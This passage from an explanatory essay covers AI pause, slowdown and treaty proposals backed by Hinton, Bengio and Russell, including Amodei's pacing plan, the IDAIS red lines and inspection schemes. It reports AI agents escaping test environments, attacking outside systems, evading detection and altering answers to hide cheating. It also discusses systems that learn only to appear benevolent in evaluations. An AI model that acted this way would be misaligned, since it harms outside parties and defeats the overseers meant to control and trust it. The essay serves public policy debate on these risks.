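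Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 468*, that developers will need ways to verify one another's claims, much as nuclear powers did. Hinton already thought this would fail. In a July 2025 interview for One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, he argued that nobody could monitor what others were developing without access to all their servers, which they would not give.

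The model also assumes that both firms know how the danger grows and agree about it. Real developers do not, and this may matter more than the difficulty of monitoring. Hinton told ABC Radio in September 2026 that the honest range for the risk is well above 1% and well below 99%. A firm that believes the risk is near the bottom of that range may keep going long after its rival would have stopped. Because stopping is permanent in the model, the model describes an indefinite halt better than the six-month pause proposed in 2023.

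### Making AI benevolent instead

Hinton thinks that if AI will be built anyway, the question is whether it will want to harm people. He compared its developers to the owner of a tiger cub. The cub will certainly be able to kill people when it grows up, so it is a fine pet only if the owner can be sure it will not want to. Hinton did not think an off switch would help for long, since a machine cleverer than its operators could talk them out of using it or interfere with it.

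Hinton told One Decision that people have about as much control over a neural network as over a child. Developers write the code that lets it learn, and the rest comes from the data. He said the most important thing with a child is to model good behaviour, yet companies train chatbots on everything they can find, including "the diaries of serial killers". He wanted urgent research into building a superintelligence that does not want to get rid of people. The people with the most resources could then build powerful benevolent machines to control the malicious ones that bad actors make.

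In August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, Hinton proposed that developers build something like maternal instincts into AI. He said a mother and her baby were the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, and that the baby can do this because the mother cares about it.

This plan avoids much of the competition problem, because a laboratory that discovers how to make AI care about people might lose little by telling everyone, whereas one that pauses falls behind its rivals. Hinton pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent nuclear war at the height of the Cold War, and he expected the United States and China to cooperate in the same way to prevent an AI takeover.

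Hinton admits that nobody knows how to create such an instinct, and nobody knows how to recognise one either. According to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of a later interview, he worried that training by reward may teach a clever system to pass its evaluations instead of changing its goals. A system that had only learned to appear to care about people could then score as well as one that did care. Finding out how to tell them apart might take many years, and developers may build superintelligence first if competition cannot be slowed. Hinton's alternative to a halt may therefore work only if development is halted, or at least slowed for a long time.

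Hinton acknowledged in Toronto that making AI benevolent would still leave the problem of bad people using it to do bad things, which he considered more urgent. To address misuse, he wanted a ban on releasing large models for anyone to download and modify. He likened such releases to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American electronics chain.

### When the companies asked to slow down

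On 12 September 2026 Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, asked for much of what Hinton had called infeasible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

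He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones, including China. He said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training. He also thought a pause in 2023 would have "made little sense", because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weaker ones available then.

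Digital Journal's *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) reported that Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis publicly supported him. Their support fits poorly with the simplest version of Hinton's argument, in which each company prefers to race whatever its rivals do. It fits better with a stag hunt, in which each company would rather slow down if the others did too. But public support doesn't commit a company to anything, and the same news agency story, as carried by Geo News, listed competition, geopolitics and the US government's reluctance as obstacles.

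Later that month, Fudenberg and Koh analysed this kind of slowdown in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate, and both firms are in danger whenever the more capable one gets ahead of that research. The firms race forever when the risk of disaster is low, but perpetual racing is no longer stable once the risk is high enough. A slowdown is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its newest capabilities until it releases them, which supports Amodei's suggestion of putting evaluators inside the companies.

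Two days after the essay appeared, Hinton told ABC Radio that Amodei's warning was sensible. Wood (2026), in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*, reported that Hinton said nobody knows whether people can control systems more intelligent than themselves, and that it would be foolish to build them until someone has solved that problem. He had told the Times nearly the same thing in 2023.

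In October Hinton gave Amodei's plan an A, and an A+ for the courage to propose it in public. But in the same interview, according to Huxiu, he said that AI will not really stop. He expected some companies and countries to be willing to slow down, but not others. He preferred to think of regulation as a steering wheel and not only a brake. He also favoured making developers prove their products safe before release, as drug companies must, which brought him close to Russell's position.

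Hinton was also unconvinced by a common argument for continuing AI development. Kennedy (2026) interviewed him in November for *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* and reported his doubts about Anthropic's case for pressing ahead in case China gets there first. She placed him in what she called the "slow it down, fast" camp. The same month, TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’* quoted him suggesting that humanity might have done better never to develop AI.

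### Six weeks

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people could not build AI safely.

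Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the files that make up the model, and that it was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety projects. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) posted to the forum LessWrong the same day, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart.

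The effect on the danger itself looks much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wrote that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and found that it would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thought this estimate was slightly too low. Anthropic continues its research during the six weeks, so most of the progress toward dangerous systems continues too.

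Lifland expected more from another of Amodei's measures, an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to help develop the next one. If the company continued this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. But Lifland's group thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. It wants a pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate.

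Anthropic's delay is therefore weak evidence against Hinton's view. It shows that a leading company will sometimes hold back without waiting for its rivals, which would not be expected in a strict prisoner's dilemma, but Hinton had already conceded in October that some companies would slow down. It does not show whether Anthropic would accept a delay long enough to lose its leading position.

Hinton's advice to companies has changed in emphasis. In 2024 he said that the speed of development was the wrong way to frame the problem, but in 2026 he backed a plan to slow it down. His forecast about a halt has not visibly changed. He said in July 2025 that there was no chance of stopping AI's development, and in October 2026 he was still saying that it would not stop. It is harder to tell whether he now expects a slowdown to succeed, because he has praised Amodei's plan without predicting that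 rivals will follow it. He has also signed calls for red lines and for a ban on superintelligence, but he may be asking for more than he expects to get, just as many people signed the 2023 letter without expecting a pause.

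## The red lines and treaties they have called for

Despite his doubts about a halt, Hinton has joined Bengio and Russell since 2023 in backing petitions and other joint texts, addressed mainly to governments. Most are proposals for regulation under which development could continue. Some also include conditions for halting it, and in an October 2025 statement the three called for a ban on building superintelligence.

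### Halting on a trigger

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in May 2024), Bengio, Hinton, Russell and 22 co-authors proposed rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain levels of capability and relax if progress slows. They hoped that an automatic trigger would be acceptable to people who disagree about how fast AI will advance, since someone who expects slow progress can more easily agree to a strict rule if they think it will never apply.

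Bengio, Hinton and Russell wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to "halt their development and deployment in response to worrying capabilities". A halt would have no fixed end date and would last until adequate protections were ready. They asked governments to build these powers immediately but not to use them yet. They listed abilities that auditors should look for, including self-replication, hacking and large-scale persuasion, but did not say what level of any ability would require a regulator to act.

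Outside auditors would work on site from the start of a model's development, with full access to its inner workings. Tests can show that a dangerous ability is present but not that it is absent, because a model that fails at hacking in one test may succeed in a slightly different setting. Under the proposal, developers would therefore bear the burden of proof and have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the system will stay within agreed limits. Such a case is harder to make for a more powerful system, so the rule would restrict the most capable systems most.

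### The dialogues with Chinese scientists

In October 2023 Bengio, Russell and two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), near Oxford. Bengio and Russell signed its statement, but Hinton did not. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists all three as signatories of the statements from Beijing and Venice in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025.

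The Beijing signatories proposed five red lines, set out in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

| Red line | What it would forbid | What a regulator would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | An AI able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | Ability |
| Power seeking | Actions by an AI that unduly increase its power and influence | Conduct |
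| Weapons | An AI that substantially helps people design weapons of mass destruction, or that violates the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Effect on what people can do |
| Cyberattacks | An AI able to carry out attacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | Ability |
| Deception | An AI able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines | Ability |

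Russell's 2023 red lines mostly concerned what products on the market do. Three of the Beijing lines concern what a system is able to do, so an AI capable of robbing a bank electronically would violate them even if it had never tried. Developers would have to avoid creating such abilities, which may mean not starting a training run or stopping one partway. Complying with the Beijing lines could therefore halt some development, although the statement's signatories did not ask for a pause.

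The IDAIS-Beijing statement is worded too loosely to enforce. Regulators would need definitions of "unduly", "substantially" and "serious". The red line on self-improvement is even harder to apply now that companies use AI to help build new AI systems. Companies stay within it as long as people approve the work and assist with it, but the signatories did not say how much assistance is enough.

For enforcement, they wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. An international audit would check each country's regulations against a global standard, and countries that fell short would lose access to global markets.

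IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from its Venice meeting, adds early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. A model below these thresholds needs only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them must present a quantitative safety case, and states "could require that independent experts approve" the case before further training or release. This is the clearest mechanism for a stop in any of the dialogues' statements, since further training would wait until the experts were convinced. However, the signatories left it to states to decide whether to require this approval.

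An international body would coordinate the national authorities and set minimum standards. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who attended, thought such a body was needed. In a report reprinted in Portside's *Sunday Science*, she asked "who are you going to call?" if models began improving themselves in six months' time.

The Shanghai signatories repeated the call for red lines, which they now said should be "global" and "verifiable", after reviewing evidence that some AI systems already undermine their developers' safety measures. The fifth meeting, in London in 2026, had a narrower subject. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Bengio and Russell as signatories but not Hinton. The London signatories warned that within a year people with minimal technical skill would have some of the hacking capabilities of states, and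 they asked governments to coordinate their defences but did not propose a halt.

### The end-of-2026 deadline

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, two non-profits launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Its signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". AI Red Lines' *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA* lists Bengio, Hinton and Russell among more than 300 prominent supporters.

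The campaign has deliberately not endorsed particular red lines, leaving diplomats and scientists to define them. Its examples include bans on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and on developing any system that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it. Most of the examples regulate how people use or release AI, but the shutdown rule could stop a system from being built, because its developer would first have to show that people could shut it down. For enforcement, the organisers suggest a treaty, national regulators with licensing powers, and an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

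The deadline was never very realistic. Even under the organisers' own plan, countries would only start treaty negotiations at the end of 2026, or begin work on a UN resolution inviting such negotiations. The organisers hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February. They later reported a workshop held during the summit, but no such endorsement. They also reported talks with diplomats from over twenty countries, and six workshops whose participants repeatedly identified the same six areas of unacceptable risk.

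The campaign's next opportunity was the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned there of an experiment on society "without a plan, and without consent", according to UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (2026). UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that he insisted that "any future agreement" deserve the world's trust. In late September Bengio was still asking the Security Council for binding agreements. The campaign had not planned for the diplomatic feat needed to reach an enforceable one by 31 December.

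### A ban on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. RTHK's *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race* (2025) names all three scientists among the signatories. They asked for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people can develop it safely and controllably.

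The proposed 2025 ban on superintelligence could last for decades, far longer than the pause the 2023 letter called for, but it is narrower. The letter would have stopped the next generation of models, whereas under the ban a laboratory could keep training better systems until it was about to build superintelligence. Recognising that moment would be as hard as telling in advance whether a model is "more powerful than GPT-4". To be safe, a regulator would have to stop training at some lower level, and the lower the level, the more of today's frontier development the ban would cover.

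The two conditions would also be hard to judge. The signatories did not say how many scientists make a broad consensus, or who would ask the public. The institute had just polled 2,000 American adults, and SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) reported that 64% wanted superhuman AI banned or put on hold until someone proves it safe. This indicates how far one country was from meeting the condition of public support, though the institute was campaigning for the ban.

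Russell, quoted by The Decoder, said the group was not calling for a ban, or even for a moratorium in the usual sense, although the statement contains the word "prohibition". His description makes sense if he reads the statement as another version of his rule that developers must show safety first, since nobody describes the testing of new medicines as a moratorium on medicine. But superintelligence, unlike new medicines, has no approved predecessors that companies can sell in the meantime. While nobody can meet the conditions, the effect is an indefinite halt.

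### Containment after the 2026 breaches

A letter from some 400 scientists in 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, followed in October 2026, after AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked outside systems. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026) does not mention Russell. The signatories want an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents that would eventually be public. Companies would have to isolate these systems from outside networks during testing and accept independent oversight.

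The letter's proposal would regulate how companies test dangerous models but would not stop them from building any. It is the most modest of these proposals and probably the easiest to adopt, since a laboratory can seal its test environment properly without falling behind its rivals.

### How a treaty would have to work

Bengio presented his own proposals to the Security Council on 23 September 2026 (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). He said that no company or country should develop AI that could cause large-scale harm, and that developers must convince independent experts a system is "safe to train and safe to deploy". He also wanted licences, compulsory incident reporting and liability insurance. Insurance would do more to prevent ordinary accidents than the worst ones, because no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe.

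An agreement along these lines would need a threshold that inspectors can measure, and the usual candidate is the amount of computation used in training. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. If an AI chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and averages 40% of that speed during training, a site with 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach the limit. Inspectors who know how many chips a site has can work out how long they have to catch a violation.

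A fixed limit on training compute would soon be out of date. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors noted in 2023 that training algorithms were becoming about 2.5 times more efficient every year. At that rate, three years later, a run of 6.4 × 10²⁴ operations, about one-sixteenth of the original limit, would produce a system about as capable as one trained at that limit today. The limit would have to keep falling, and each year more companies could afford to exceed it. Developers can also improve a model a great deal after the main training run, so inspectors would have to test capabilities too.

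Countries would then have to declare their large computing sites. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes checking these declarations against chip makers' production and sales records, satellite images and electricity consumption. This is much easier because only a few companies make advanced chips, but the chip count would have to be accurate. If a country had a million of the chips in the example above and hid 5% of them, those 50,000 could complete a forbidden run in about 58 days.

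Under the rest of the AI Frontiers proposal, the United States and China would place inspectors in each other's frontier laboratories. The inspectors could read internal messages, code and records of computer use, but not change anything. They could also question employees and examine whichever jobs were using the most computing power. Companies already do much of this monitoring, since they log their experiments and many record their employees' screens. The method needs no new technology, unlike schemes that try to verify a chip's activity without revealing what it is computing.

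The proposal accepts Hinton's point that inspectors would need very wide access, but argues that companies would lose little by granting it, since foreign governments can already steal their secrets. This is the least convincing step, because a company that expects some theft still has reason to keep a rival country's inspectors out of its offices. The suggestion that inspectors might use a company's own AI agents to search its records also looks unwise after a year in which, as Bengio told the Security Council, agents altered answers to hide their cheating.

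Finally, the parties would need a response to violations. In the payoff example of the two laboratories, any penalty that makes racing alone worth less than pausing together would remove the temptation to cheat. Loss of market access, the penalty proposed in Beijing, might deter a company that sells abroad, but it would matter less to a government that wanted the system for its armed forces. For a country that refuses inspection, an AI Frontiers article suggests cutting off chip supplies, sabotaging suppliers or launching cyberattacks on training runs. It also warns that retaliatory sabotage could grow into a wider conflict, one of the dangers a treaty is supposed to prevent.

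### The comparison with nuclear weapons

In mid-September Bengio told the news agency AFP that AI is "an international challenge, a bit like nuclear weapons are an international challenge". He also called for institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards in the interview, which The Korea Times published as *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). By November his language was more urgent, and CBS News quoted him in the headline *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

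The comparison works well politically. As Hinton had also pointed out, rivals can cooperate against a danger they share. Washington and Moscow signed arms treaties while they distrusted each other, and for more than two decades their inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases. Enriched uranium and advanced chips are also alike in that they are hard to make and require large facilities that are difficult to hide.

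The comparison with nuclear arms control works less well for verification. Inspectors can count warheads, but a trained model is a file that someone can copy in minutes, and a treaty that missed one copy might fail to control the model at all. Data centres that train forbidden systems can also serve ordinary customers. Unlike warheads, which earn nothing in peacetime, AI is already a large business, so companies and their customers would lose out every day by giving up the next model.

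Arms control has a mixed record too. The AI Red Lines campaign cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 as proof that enemies can cooperate, but the convention has no inspection body, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent, since its inspectors have overseen the destruction of all 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. The difference between the two treaties supports the three scientists' insistence on verification.

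### The opposition

Yann LeCun, the third "godfather" of AI, did not sign the October letter. He argues that the recent incidents were engineering failures and do not point to an existential risk. He is at least partly right, because agents cannot attack outside systems from a properly sealed test environment. But three weeks earlier, Bengio had told the Security Council that the agents had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, and that many independent experts had confirmed this. Better containment would limit the damage such agents can do, but would not explain why they tried to evade detection. The disagreement matters more for a ban on superintelligence than for the October letter, because better containment is also the remedy for an engineering failure.

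Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology commissioner, answered the letter by saying that the AI Act is already sufficient to deal with rogue AI. The Act gives Europe more power over AI companies than most governments have. None of the three seems to have replied to her directly, but Bengio had told the Security Council that no country can contain the threat alone. European law is a weak safeguard against an accident inside an American or Chinese laboratory before the system goes on sale in Europe. The EU's position is also less settled than Virkkunen's remark suggests. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said she would invite the largest laboratories to discuss how to support their efforts to "pace the frontier".

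The American government is a bigger obstacle, because most of the leading companies are under its jurisdiction. President Donald Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" on 14 September. Bengio told the Security Council the following week that he understood why people suspected the companies of a "marketing stunt", but that the dangers were "real and imminent". Trump had discussed AI guardrails with Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, earlier in the year, so he may be more open to an agreement than his remark implies.

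Recent UN votes give less reason for hope. In November 2025 the United States and Russia opposed two non-binding UN resolutions on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A General Assembly committee passed one of them, on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems, by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. A year earlier, under President Joe Biden, the United States had agreed with China that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

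China has its own reasons to be wary of a slowdown. If it were agreed while American companies are ahead, it would preserve their lead, and Amodei's plan has the democracies settle terms among themselves before they approach Beijing. The Chinese government says it wants global rules, but wants them negotiated in a different forum. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), issued in Shanghai in July, calls for "true multilateralism" with the UN in the central role. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar statements by Chinese leaders. MIRI, an American research institute co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, favours an international halt, so it has a motive to interpret these statements generously.

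Bengio replies that the race "threatens every nation", including whichever one is ahead. Russell made a similar case in Shanghai in 2025, telling Jin that he hoped to reduce the "arms race mentality" (*AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI 'Arms Race' End, Safety First*, 2025). The dialogues may have been more persuasive than either remark, because Chinese scientists helped to write the red lines. After the 2024 Beijing meeting, they and their foreign colleagues presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to IDAIS. For those officials, admitting American inspectors to Chinese laboratories would be a much bigger concession than welcoming the proposal.
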